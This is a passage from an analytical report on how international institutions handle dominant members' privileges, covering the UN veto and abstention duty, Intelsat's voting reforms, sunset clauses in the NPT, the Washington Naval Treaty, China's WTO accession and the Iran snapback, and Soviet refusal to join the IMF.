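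The Council has used this route eight times, most recently over Ukraine in February 2022, after a gap of forty years. The Assembly has used it five times. It has recommended military help only once, in 1951 for Korea, where the Council had already acted. Its other recommendations have had modest practical results. In November 2022 it called for a register of the damage Russia had done in Ukraine, and six months later the Council of Europe set one up. The Assembly can also do such things in ordinary session. In 2016 it created a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria without invoking Uniting for Peace. The lawyer Larry Johnson argues that the procedure has lost most of its purpose now that the Assembly meets all year.

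No state has to obey an Assembly recommendation, so the procedure cannot replace sanctions or an authorisation of force. States that benefit from a way round a veto may also find it used against them once the membership changes. Western governments created this procedure when they had a reliable majority in the Assembly, but since 1997 other states have used it repeatedly to criticise Israel, over American objections.

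### The neglected duty to abstain

Article 27 of the Charter limits the veto by requiring parties to a dispute to abstain from some votes, but members have largely stopped observing this rule. Security Council Report cites eight cases in which parties abstained between 1946 and 1951, involving India, Britain and Egypt. One scholar has counted 16 failures to comply from 1952 to 1990. The usual example of later compliance is Argentina, which did not vote in 1960 on its complaint that the transfer of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann to Israel had harmed its sovereignty.

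Russia's vetoes on Ukraine revived interest in the abstention rule. When Russia vetoed a draft resolution on the planned referendum in Crimea in 2014, no Council member objected that it should have abstained. The other permanent members may have kept quiet to protect their own votes in future disputes. By the Council's yearly debate on working methods in November 2025, many states outside the Council were calling for the rule to be applied, but no Council member was.

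On 27 March 2026 Liechtenstein and 14 other states circulated a draft Assembly resolution to revive the duty. It would treat a state as a party to a dispute if it has threatened or used force in violation of the Charter or has a competing territorial claim with another state. It would invite Council members to state publicly whether they consider a fellow member to be a party, and would ask the Council for a special report whenever anyone invokes the rule. The Benelux and Nordic countries, Australia and Switzerland welcomed the initiative in April. The African Group also wanted members to observe the existing duty. Mexico would widen the definition to include a Council member that gives substantial military support, including arms, to one side in a conflict.

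Because the duty is already in the Charter, the draft needs no Charter amendment and no ratification by any permanent member, an advantage over almost every other proposal. But the Council applies its own rules, and a permanent member can deny that it is a party or that a "dispute" exists. It can also argue that a draft belongs under Chapter VII, where the duty does not apply. Sponsors could answer that last argument by expressly citing Chapter VI. An aggressor could not lawfully veto the resulting resolution on peaceful settlement, but it could still veto any proposal for sanctions or force.

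## A leading share that shrank by agreement: Intelsat

The leading states in the IMF, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the UN Security Council have kept their privileges, and each can block a change that would end them. The United States once held a similar position in Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, which governments set up in 1964 to carry telephone calls and television between continents. The United States had a majority of the votes, and an American company managed the satellites. But the US government later signed a treaty that capped the country's vote at 40 percent, removed its veto and set a date for the company's management to end.

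### Why the United States shared a system it could have built alone

In early 1964 only the United States had launched a communications satellite. In its *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, written for a meeting with European governments that February, the US State Department expected Europe to need many years to launch a competing system. The American company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), began in February 1963 as a privately owned firm with a mandate from Congress, according to its anniversary booklet, COMSAT (1978). It ordered its first satellite before any international agreement existed, and its share sale raised $200 million, as much as Intelsat's founders later budgeted for the whole system.

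Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives several reasons why the United States still wanted partners. A satellite link needs a ground station at each end, and foreign governments had to build these stations or let Americans build them. The United States also needed other countries to agree to reserve radio frequencies for space, in a body where each country had one vote.

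The American government's main motive was political. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first man in space, and President Kennedy wanted a success to counter it. A network that also served developing countries would spread American influence there. The telephone company AT&T had plans for a global system, but its satellites would have moved across the sky and needed expensive ground stations. Most of the profitable traffic also ran between North America and Europe. The American government got geostationary satellites through Intelsat, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations.

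The position paper also explains why the first agreement was temporary. It said that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years of the system", and that the Europeans would probably demand assurances about the final organisation in return for letting COMSAT manage the early one. The company's newsletter, COMSAT News (1969), later gave a more neutral reason, that the technology was changing too fast to foresee what permanent rules would require. Both reasons may be true, but only the first explains why the Europeans cared so much about a promise to renegotiate.

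COMSAT wanted to negotiate with each European government separately, but the Europeans insisted on negotiating together. A British diplomat quoted in the US State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, a volume of diplomatic papers, said that London and Paris considered the political stake "enormous". The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia to counterbalance the European bloc.

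### The interim rules

The 1964 rules, printed in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each member a quota that set both its share of the costs and its votes on the governing committee. Negotiators based the quotas on expected international telephone traffic. According to Forethought, they also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American quota because it included calls to places such as Hawaii.

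The committee tried to act unanimously, and usually did. If it failed, a majority of the votes cast settled ordinary questions, so the United States could win alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and charges, needed the support of members whose combined votes exceeded the largest member's by at least 12.5. If the committee had not decided after 60 days, this margin fell to 8.5, but only for the choice of satellites for the first global network and for particular budget items, contracts and launches for the early system.

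New members could take at most 17 percent of the votes between them, and the founders' quotas shrank in proportion to make room.

| | At the start | After new members take the full 17 percent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| New members | 0 | 17.0 |
| Votes needed for an important decision | 73.5 | 63.1 |
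| Votes needed after 60 days, where the lower figure applies | 69.5 | 59.1 |

Forethought gives the starting American share as 60.1 percent and the floor as 50.5 percent. These figures are inconsistent, because 83 percent of 60.1 is only 49.9. The annex to the agreement lists the starting share as 61 percent, and 83 percent of that is 50.6. With a share just above half, the United States could still win ordinary votes alone, which it could not have done with 49.9 percent.

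The floor also did less for the American veto than Forethought implies. Unlike the IMF's fixed thresholds, Intelsat's moved with the largest member's vote. If that member has a share w and a decision needs m more than w, the others can pass it alone only if 1 − w is at least w + m. The largest member therefore has a veto as long as

w > (1 − m) / 2

With m at 12.5 percent, any share above 43.75 percent would have preserved the United States' veto over important decisions. The limit on newcomers protected its majority on all other decisions.

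At first, the requirement for 12.5 extra votes gave the Europeans a joint veto, because Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them. But after 60 days the United States needed only 8.5 extra votes for decisions on the early satellites, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not stop them. Enlargement reduced the American share and changed the balance in two ways. Any dilution of the three countries' quotas left them just short of 8.5, so the United States needed another partner. But once new members from outside Europe held about 4.4 percent of the votes, the United States could reach 12.5 with them and the original three, without any European support.

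A quorum rule also protected the other members. The members present had to have, in total, at least 8.5 votes more than the largest member, so the United States could not hold a valid meeting by itself.

COMSAT was both the American member and the manager of the system. It chose contractors and signed contracts, but needed the committee's approval for any contract above $500,000. In return for their money, the other members received a share of the charges for using the satellites, royalty-free use of inventions made under the shared contracts, and a preference for their own firms when competing bids were equally good.

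### A promise to renegotiate

The 1964 agreement required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and the members were to aim for new arrangements by 1 January 1970. These had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and let all parties help determine general policy.

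The agreement did not say that the American vote should fall, so the promise was a review clause with a duty to negotiate. Because the interim rules stayed in force until new ones replaced them, the United States would keep its majority and COMSAT would keep the management if the talks failed. Other members could leave on three months' notice, but most had no other satellites to use.

The first conference met in Washington in February 1969. Abbott Washburn, an American participant, recalled in a COMSAT History interview that Intelsat by then had about 69 members, which wanted an international organisation, not one dominated by the United States. A committee spent the rest of the year reducing the number of competing proposals. At a second conference in early 1970, Japan and Australia, two of the countries the United States had brought in to offset Europe, offered a compromise that formed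 the basis of the final draft. The negotiators concluded the text on 21 May 1971, according to a Belgian Chamber of Representatives paper. It came into force on 12 February 1973, three years later than planned.

The treaty could not take effect without American consent, because two thirds of the interim members, together holding two thirds of the quotas, had to approve it.

### What the United States gave up

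The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) contains the permanent rules.

| | Interim rules | Permanent rules |
|---|---|---|
| American vote | 61 percent, with a floor of 50.6 as members joined | At most 40 percent |
| Ordinary decisions | The United States could win alone | Procedural questions only: one vote for each governor |
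| Extra support the United States needed for important decisions | 12.5 percent, or 8.5 on some after 60 days | At least 26.7 percent, from three or more other governors |
| American veto | Yes | No |
| Manager | COMSAT, with no end date | COMSAT for six years, then the organisation's own staff |

A Board of Governors of about 20 members, plus up to five representing regional groups of small investors, took over most of the committee's work. Each governor's vote depended on how much the members he represented used the satellites. The organisation recalculated voting shares as traffic changed, so a member that used the system more gained votes without needing the others' consent, whereas rising states at the IMF must ask other members to approve a transfer.

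No governor could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, and the other governors split any excess equally. Suppose the Board has 20 governors and the American share of use is 50 percent. The United States casts 40 percent, and the other 19 governors split the remaining 10 points, gaining about half a point each. The cap applied only to votes, so the United States could still own half of the investment.

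A substantive decision could pass in either of two ways:

- At least four governors with two thirds of the votes supported it.
- All but three of the governors supported it, whatever their weight.

With 40 percent of the votes, the United States could stop a decision from passing the first way, since the others had only 60 percent, less than the two thirds required. It needed three more governors to stop one from passing the second way, so nearly all the others together could still overrule a large user.

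Every state also had one vote in a new Assembly of Parties, which decided substantive questions by two thirds of those present. The Assembly handled treaty amendments, confirmed the director general and gave its views on long-term policy. This was a limited concession, because the Board kept control of budgets, contracts and charges. The companies and government agencies that invested in the system had a separate Meeting of Signatories. The treaty gave each of them one vote there, although Forethought describes the voting as weighted.

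The amendment rule made the loss of the veto hard to reverse. An amendment approved by the Assembly still needed ratification, either by two thirds of the members with two thirds of the investment or by 85 percent of the members regardless of investment. In an organisation of 80 states, the United States would have needed 12 others to block ratification by the second route.

COMSAT's role as manager ended on a fixed schedule, so the company could not prolong it by holding up agreement on a successor. The Board had to begin a study of the alternatives within a year of the treaty's entry into force and report within four, and the Assembly had to adopt a new structure within five. A director general was to take over management by the end of 1976 and supervise COMSAT until its contract ended in February 1979. The company could still compete for technical work after that, since the treaty required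 the director general to contract out as much as was practicable.

### Why the leader kept its word

The United States could have refused every proposal and kept the interim rules, but that would have risked what it had gained from them. By 1969 Intelsat's satellites covered every inhabited continent, and the United States had already won the decision it cared about most, the choice of geostationary satellites. Forethought argues that the United States had knowingly traded later influence for control of these early choices. The 1964 position paper is good evidence for this, because it predicted both the early monopoly and the European demand.

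Members owned their ground stations, and an Intelsat satellite had little commercial use if they connected those stations to another system. The obvious danger was a rival European system. American policy, set out in *National Security Action Memoranda*, was to withhold critical space technology from projects that conflicted with a single global system. But a memorandum in the US National Archives warned that if Washington launched an independent Canadian satellite, it could not then refuse to launch a European regional one.

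Refusing launches also gave Europe a reason to build its own rocket. In January 1971 the American diplomat Johnson, in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs*, told COMSAT's president that the government would prefer Europe to put the money for a rocket into the American programme planned to follow the Apollo moon landings. The Europeans wanted assurance that if they did, the United States would launch their regional satellites.

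The 1971 treaty let members set up such systems after consulting the Assembly, which would advise whether the systems might do Intelsat "significant economic harm". Johnson proposed to guarantee a launch only if two thirds of the Assembly supported the project, and he saw "only the remotest possibility" of that support if the United States objected. The United States was giving up votes but expected to keep a good deal of influence through its rockets.

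The military stakes inside Intelsat were modest by then. In 1964 the Defense Department had planned to share COMSAT's satellites. The European governments called the plan a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join a system half reserved for American forces. Armed forces later set up separate satellites, and the permanent treaty exempted systems built solely for national security. The United States therefore did not have to submit its military communications to other countries' votes.

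The United States probably also had Cold War reasons to compromise, since an organisation that most of its members resented would have reflected badly on American leadership. There is stronger evidence of this motive in the decision to found Intelsat than in the concessions of 1971.

### The rival that stayed out

From 1963, the United States several times invited the Soviet Union to discuss a global system. When Moscow agreed in February 1964, the State Department's legal adviser, Abram Chayes, recommended waiting until June, when the talks with Europe would be far enough along to make "the risks of Soviet participation" minimal. The Soviet delegates who came to Geneva that month objected to American majority control based on telephone traffic. They asked why television counted for so little, and complained that the committee could impose onerous terms on countries that joined late.

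Any rule based on international calls would have given the Soviet Union few votes, because most of its long-distance traffic was domestic. It stayed out and launched its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik remained small, and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly of international satellite communications for more than a decade. Communist China joined Intelsat in August 1977, eight months after Taiwan's withdrawal took effect. By then the United States no longer had a veto, but its relations with China had also improved, so China's entry does not show that the new voting rule attracted it.

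Intelsat shows that a technological leader can accept a smaller vote, lose its veto and hand over management on a fixed date. The United States needed foreign ground stations, expected its lead to shrink and could keep military systems outside the agreement. Because these conditions all held at once, the case does not show which of them was necessary. A leader that expected its lead to grow, or could use the technology without foreign help, would have had less reason to make these concessions in 1971, and the interim agreement would have let it keep its majority.

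## Setting an end date: four privileges that were meant to be temporary

COMSAT's management of Intelsat ended on the date fixed in the treaty, but other time limits have worked less well. A privilege can continue past its end date, or end in a way that leaves both sides worse off, and the wording of the clause often shows in advance which outcome is likely.

### Four choices in the drafting

A sunset clause needs a trigger, which can be a date or an event. Nobody can dispute whether a date has arrived, but it may come at a bad time. An event can be tied more closely to the reason for the privilege, but somebody has to decide whether it has happened, and the holder has an incentive to deny it. A drafter can combine the two. For example, Arden's veto in the invented satellite service could end after ten years or when Arden pays less than 30 percent of the costs, whichever comes first.

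The drafter then chooses whether the privilege ends automatically or comes up for review. Poland's right to ask for votes under the old EU weights lapsed automatically in 2017. UN members have never held the conference that was supposed to review the Charter.

If members can renew the privilege, it matters who votes. Suppose renewal requires more than half of the service's 100 votes and Arden can use its own 40. Arden then needs only one of Brill, Corran and Dace, and could probably win that state's support with a favour. If only the other four states vote, and renewal requires two thirds of their 60 votes, Arden has to persuade three of them.

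The default at expiry decides who can afford to wait.

| If the members agree on nothing | Who gains from refusing to negotiate |
|---|---|
| The privilege ends and the treaty continues | The states without the privilege |
| The privilege continues | The holder |
| The whole treaty ends | Whichever state would do best without it |
| A compromise in the treaty applies, such as half the old privilege | Whichever state prefers that compromise to a likely deal |

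### Why states often choose agreements that end

In *The Continent of International Law*, the political scientist Koremenos (2020) studied a random sample of international agreements and found that the typical one has a finite duration, as do over 80 percent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. Koremenos (2019) argues that under common conditions the end date is what makes a promise credible. Both this argument and the frequency of end dates fit poorly with the usual view that states make their promises credible by restricting their own future choices.

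Suppose that, through bad luck, Elm starts losing 2 units a year from its membership of the satellite service, and that it would lose 12 units in trust by breaking the treaty. If the treaty has four years left, Elm would lose only 8 units by staying, so it stays and asks for better terms when the treaty expires. If the treaty had no end date, Elm's losses from staying would pass 12 units after six years, so it would have a reason to leave now.

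Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, treats a limited term as insurance. States should want it more when the future is uncertain and they dislike risk, and less when renegotiation is difficult. A limited term may also make the first agreement easier to reach. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014), a research note that used a random sample, found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. Governments may choose short terms for matters that are easy to settle anyway, which could explain some of the gap.

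Most of this research concerns agreements that end as a whole, when every member stands to lose something and so has a reason to renegotiate. If one state's privilege ends inside a treaty that continues, only the holder loses. The research therefore supports time limits in general, but a drafter cannot use it to predict how a dominant state will behave as its own privilege runs out.

Four cases give some idea of the possible endings.

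| Agreement | Holder of the privilege | End point | Default | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Five states with nuclear weapons | A conference after 25 years | Unclear; both options in the text prolonged the treaty | Extended without limit in 1995 |
| Washington Naval Treaty | The United States and Britain, with the largest fleets | Any member could end it from 31 December 1936 | It continued until one member gave notice, then ended for all | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
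| China's terms of entry to the WTO | Countries importing Chinese goods | 11 December 2016 | Part of the clause expired | Importers kept similar methods |
| Iran nuclear deal | Participants able to trigger the return of UN sanctions | 18 October 2025 | Once triggered, sanctions returned unless the Council voted otherwise | Sanctions returned, but Russia and China rejected the result |

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: 25 years, then for ever

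The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in March 1970. It let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons in return for a promise, in Article VI, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire them. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted a treaty without an end date, but governments such as Italy's and West Germany's did not want to accept the restriction permanently before seeing how it worked. They compromised on a 25-year term, followed by a conference.

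Under Article X, a majority of the parties, 90 of 178, could choose at that conference between extending the treaty indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods. The article did not include an option to end the treaty at once or specify what would happen if neither extension won a majority.

The states without nuclear weapons therefore had one opportunity to set a price. Some feared that an unlimited extension would let the nuclear states keep their arsenals in perpetuity without having to account for them, as the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* recounts. Indonesia and ten other non-aligned states proposed rolling periods of 25 years, which would have brought another decision in 2020. Indonesia and South Africa also proposed linking an unlimited extension to stronger reviews and a set of disarmament principles, and this approach prevailed. The other members received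 several promises:

- Review conferences would continue every five years, with more preparatory meetings between them.
- Negotiators would complete a ban on nuclear tests by 1996 and begin talks on a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons.
- The nuclear states would make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their weapons.
- Members would work towards a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

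The nuclear states had also made concessions before the decision. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, lists declarations by all five on not using nuclear weapons against states without them, and movement on an American demand for an easy exit from the test ban after ten years.

The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, found a way to avoid a vote. According to the record of the NPT Review Conference (1995), he told delegates that a majority for extension clearly existed. The decision they adopted on 11 May, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1996), made the treaty permanent "as a majority exists", so opponents only had to accept that they were outnumbered.

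The Acronym Institute's *ACRONYM Report No.7* (1995) calls the package politically binding, but the extension did not depend on the nuclear states keeping their promises. Within two days, the conference closed without a final declaration because members could not agree on how well they had carried out the treaty. A majority could make the privilege permanent, but a joint verdict on the nuclear states' conduct needed consensus, so those states had to agree to it.

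The test ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, and governments have never concluded a ban on producing weapons material. The last three review conferences have failed. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that in 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a conference on the Middle East zone, a subject of the 1995 package. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. In May 2026 the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran that Iran rejected. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

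Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the habit of letting one regional dispute decide the whole conference. Many non-nuclear states have a broader complaint. Members of a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons rejected nuclear deterrence as a "fallacy" at its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026 (*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). The Arms Control Association's statement to that conference, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), accused the five of failing to meet their most basic disarmament duties and noted that the last treaties capping the largest arsenals have expired.

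Even so, the 1995 decision was not clearly bad for these states. The NPT also binds their neighbours, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, and delegates in 2026 restated their general support for the treaty. A threat to let it lapse would have been as frightening to many of these states as to the nuclear powers. A further 25-year term would have given them another chance to bargain, though perhaps without much leverage.

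### The Washington naval ratios: one notice ends the treaty for all

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. The American and British fleets could each replace ships up to a total of 525,000 tons, Japan's up to 315,000, and the French and Italian fleets up to 175,000 each. Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American total and got 60. It accepted partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, also believed that Japan would lose an unrestricted building race.

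The treaty ran until 31 December 1936 and would then continue until two years after any member gave notice. One member's notice ended it for all five. The members had to meet within a year of the notice, but they did not have to agree on anything, and the treaty set no limits for the period after it ended. Japan could therefore end the American and British advantage without anyone's consent, but doing so would also end the treaty's limits on the American and British fleets.

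Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty. At a conference in London it demanded equal limits, and it walked out in January 1936 when the others refused. The treaty's battleship limits ended on schedule that December.

Japanese discontent was visible by 1930, when an earlier London conference extended ratios to other warships. Japan gained equality in submarines and about 70 percent of the American total in light cruisers and destroyers, but only about 60 percent in heavy cruisers. The naval staff fought the deal. In November a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi, who had forced its ratification, and Hamaguchi died the following year. Japanese leaders could defend the ratio in 1922 as the best available, but by 1930 it had become a national grievance, and the treaty had no timetable for changing it.

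Ending the treaty did not give Japan lasting equality. In July 1940 the US Congress authorised an expansion of the American fleet by about 70 percent, which Japan could not match. The Washington Treaty had restrained an expensive race for 14 years. Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931 had damaged relations for reasons that had little to do with tonnage, so a different voting rule or schedule might not have kept Japan in. But the default made the choice harsher than necessary, because Japan could only keep the old ratio or have no limits at all.

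### China and the WTO: which words expired?

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 11 December 2001 under terms that gave importing countries an advantage in dumping cases. Dumping usually means exporting a product for less than its price at home, and an importing country may charge a duty to cancel the difference. If a Chinese bicycle sells for 100 in China and 95 abroad, the duty can be about 5 percent of the export price. Section 15 of China's accession protocol let investigators ignore Chinese prices, on the ground that the state distorted them. If they used another country's costs and arrived at 140, the duty could rise to 47 percent.

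The section contained three relevant parts:

- An introduction said that investigators would use either Chinese prices or a method not based on a strict comparison with them.
- Paragraph (a)(i) required investigators to use Chinese prices if producers clearly showed that market conditions prevailed in their industry.
- Paragraph (a)(ii) permitted another method if the producers could not show this.

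A later sentence ended paragraph (a)(ii), "in any event", after 15 years. It left the introduction and paragraph (a)(i) in place.

China took this to mean that every importing country had to use Chinese prices from 11 December 2016, because the permission to reject them had expired. The United States and the European Union replied that the remaining text must still have some effect. If producers could still secure the use of Chinese prices by proving market conditions, investigators could presumably still reject those prices when producers failed to prove them. The United States also argued that the general trade rules had always allowed investigators to reject prices not set by a market.

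China filed complaints against both the United States and the European Union on 12 December 2016. The American case never reached a panel. In the European case, China asked the panel to suspend its work in June 2019, and the case lapsed a year later without a published ruling. By then, both still had much of the privilege's practical effect. The EU had replaced its list of non-market economies with a test for "significant distortions" in any country's prices, which its investigators could apply to China, and the US Commerce Department had decided in 2017 to keep treating China as a non-market economy.

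Anyone could have seen the problem in 2001 by reading the text without paragraph (a)(ii). China had some reason for confidence, since the WTO's Appellate Body remarked in 2011 that the provisions of paragraph (a) would expire in 2016, although it was deciding a different question. The drafters could have avoided the dispute by using the wording of Section 16 of the same protocol, which allowed special limits on surges of Chinese imports and provided that application of "this Section" would end after 12 years. Section 16 ended in 2013 without a comparable dispute.

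### The Iran deal: a default that a veto could not stop

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran was to cap the number of its working centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, for ten years, and its enrichment level and uranium stockpile for 15 years. UN Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal and was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

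The Western governments did not want to lift UN sanctions if Russia or China could later veto their return. The negotiators solved this by changing the question on which the Council would vote. Security Council Report (2025) sets out the procedure, known as snapback:

1. A participant that sees "significant non-performance" takes its complaint to the deal's own dispute process, which has up to 35 days.
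2. If the dispute remains, the participant can notify the Security Council, which starts a 30-day clock.
3. If no member has proposed a resolution to continue the sanctions relief within ten days, the Council's president must propose one and put it to a vote.
4. If the Council does not adopt that resolution within the 30 days, the old sanctions return.

Normally a state that wants sanctions needs nine votes and no veto. Under snapback, the states that opposed sanctions had to meet that requirement to pass a resolution keeping them lifted. A Russian or Chinese vote against the resolution would only have helped to bring the sanctions back, and Britain, France or the United States could ensure their return by vetoing it.

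Britain, France and Germany used the procedure on 28 August 2025. They had to give notice by 18 September to complete it before the resolution expired. South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, submitted a draft with a single operative paragraph to keep the sanctions lifted. *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) reports that only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted for it on 19 September. Nine members voted against and two abstained, so relief would have ended even without the Western vetoes. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for six more months by the same numbers, according to *Security Council fails to adopt resolution extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (United Nations, 2025). The 30 days ran out on 27 September, New York time.

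Iran, Russia and China denied that the notice was valid. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) argued that the three governments had bypassed the dispute process. China had also accused them of failing to keep their side of the deal. The two sides now disagree about whether Resolution 2231 is still in force. China told a later Council meeting that the resolution had expired on 18 October 2025. Britain replied, according to the United Nations' *Non-proliferation* transcript, that snapback had kept it in force and revived six older resolutions.

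The sanctions could return by default without Russian or Chinese support, but enforcing them required it. The revived sanctions included a panel of experts to report violations. The Council never appointed the panel's members, because this required consensus (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). Russia and China then vetoed the panel's renewal in September 2026. The Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that the United States would concentrate on getting a chair for the sanctions committee and updating the list of targets.

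In 2020, the United States tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the deal, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. Most Council members rejected this argument and carried on as if no notice had been given. No court or official had the power to decide whether a notice was valid, so in practice its effect depended on other governments accepting it. The 15-year limits on enrichment were also due to outlast snapback by about five years, so a participant that waited for a clear breach of those limits might have found that snapback had already expired.

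### Rules for a clause that has to end something

Four cases with such different subjects cannot establish general laws, but they do show several mistakes that a drafter can avoid.

- **End the privilege and keep the treaty.** If the only way to remove an unequal term is to terminate everything, a dissatisfied state has to choose between its grievance and the benefits of cooperation, as Japan did.
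- **Write the replacement rule into the original text.** It can be a compromise. The naval powers could have provided for Japan's ratio to rise by a few points every five years unless all members agreed otherwise.
- **Allow renewal only for fixed periods, and leave the holder out of the vote.** One majority should not be able to remove every later opportunity to bargain.
- **Attach a consequence to each promise made in return for renewal.** For instance, the renewed privilege could lapse after five years unless a majority of the other members find that the holder has kept its word. A review that works by consensus gives the holder a veto over the finding.
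- **Name everything that ends.** The drafter should delete the expiring words, read the rest as a hostile lawyer would, and remove anything that could support the old practice.
- **Decide who judges a disputed trigger.** A named court or panel should have a short deadline for ruling on whether an event has happened or a notice is valid, with a stated result if it fails to rule.
- **Give enforcement the same default as the obligation.** If duties return automatically, the inspectors, their budget and their chair should return with them, and the power to enforce a limit should last at least as long as the limit.

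The holder of a privilege will resist a firm sunset clause more than a vague one, because it can see what it will lose. The obvious concession is a later end date, which the other EU governments gave Poland. A long privilege that reliably ends may be better for the other members than a short one that the holder can renew or reinterpret.

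## Checking whether a rival would join

Most states that accepted American leadership in the early IMF and Intelsat were allies that depended on the United States for defence. Their consent is therefore weak evidence that a hostile or competing power would accept the same rules. A designer who needs a rival to join can learn more from how rivals responded to earlier invitations.

Such cases can be compared by what the rival could block alone, what the others could make it do, what it could gain, and whether it joined.

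| Institution | Rival | Could block alone | Others could make it | Could gain | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council, 1945 | Soviet Union | Any substantive decision | Obey sanctions, but none that it had vetoed | Great-power rank and a say over the use of force | Yes |
| IMF, 1945 | Soviet Union | A change in its own quota and little else | Pay in gold and report economic data | Loans and goodwill | No |
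| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Soviet Union | Nothing, once the treaty was in force | Give up control of its nuclear industry and face punishment | An eventual end to the American bomb | No |
| International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 | Soviet Union | Nothing | Pay a share of the budget | A lasting seat and a watch on other states | Yes |
| Global Environment Facility, 1994 | Rich donors and poor recipients | Nothing alone, but each group could block | Follow the conditions of a grant | Grants, or control over how others spent them | Yes, both groups |
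| International Seabed Authority, 1994 | United States | Decisions about money | Mine only under international rules | Secure rights to mining sites | No |
| Board of Peace, 2026 | China, Russia, Britain and France | Nothing | Almost nothing | Access to its chairman | No, at its launch |

### The Soviet Union and the IMF

In 1945 the Soviet Union joined the UN with a veto in the Security Council. That December it declined to join the IMF, where it would have had many votes but little power to block decisions.

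The founders had tried to make membership attractive. American officials first suggested a Soviet quota of about $760 million, but the quota was $1,200 million in the final list in the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund*. Only the American quota of $2,750 million and the British quota of $1,300 million were larger. Conway explains in *How Russia bossed the room at Bretton Woods* that Soviet delegates wanted a large quota for its prestige.

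If every country with a quota on the list had joined, the Soviet Union would have held 12.4 percent of the votes and the United States 28 percent. Changing quotas at that time required 80 percent of the votes. Even if Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia had always voted with Moscow, the four countries would have had 16.3 percent and would have needed another partner with about as many votes as India to block a change.

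The Soviet Union would have had two narrow vetoes. It could have blocked changes to its own quota, a right every member had under the original text in "The World and Japan" Database (1945). It could also have blocked any uniform change in the gold value of all currencies, which required approval from every member with at least 10 percent of quotas. Neither veto would have helped Moscow get a loan or stop one.

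Membership would also have obliged the Soviet government to disclose figures it treated as secret, such as its gold reserves. The Fund later enforced such disclosure duties. According to the IMF's *Toward Universal Membership*, Czechoslovakia had to withdraw in 1954 because it had not supplied information about its exchange rate policy.

These facts suggest that Moscow refused because it would have had duties without protection, but Soviet records complicate that explanation. Minkova traced the decision through Russian archives in *The Economic Roots of the Cold War* (2018). In early 1944, Soviet experts expected no economic gain from the Fund and valued it only for political influence. But in November 1945, a special government commission recommended joining before the founders' terms lapsed at the end of the year. On 21 December, officials warned the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov,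 that a refusal would help Western opponents of cooperation. Eight days later, Molotov told the American ambassador that the Soviet government needed more time to study the matter.

Minkova thinks the Soviet government was holding out for an American loan. It had asked for $6 billion in January 1945, and the US Treasury Secretary had proposed offering $10 billion, but no loan followed. Instructions for Soviet negotiators from May 1946 support this view, because they allowed the delegation to promise IMF membership if Washington agreed to the loan and settled wartime debts. Minkova concedes that nobody has proved this motive. Pechatnov (2017), in *The Soviet Union and the Bretton Woods Conference*, also finds that the experts favoured membership, but thinks the Kremlin overruled them because of Cold War calculations.

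The Fund kept the offer open for another year, and a Soviet observer attended the first meeting of its governors in March 1946. That November, the American ambassador in Moscow, Smith, complained that the Soviet Union gained bargaining power by neither joining such bodies nor clearly refusing. Russia joined in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

### The Baruch Plan and the order of concessions

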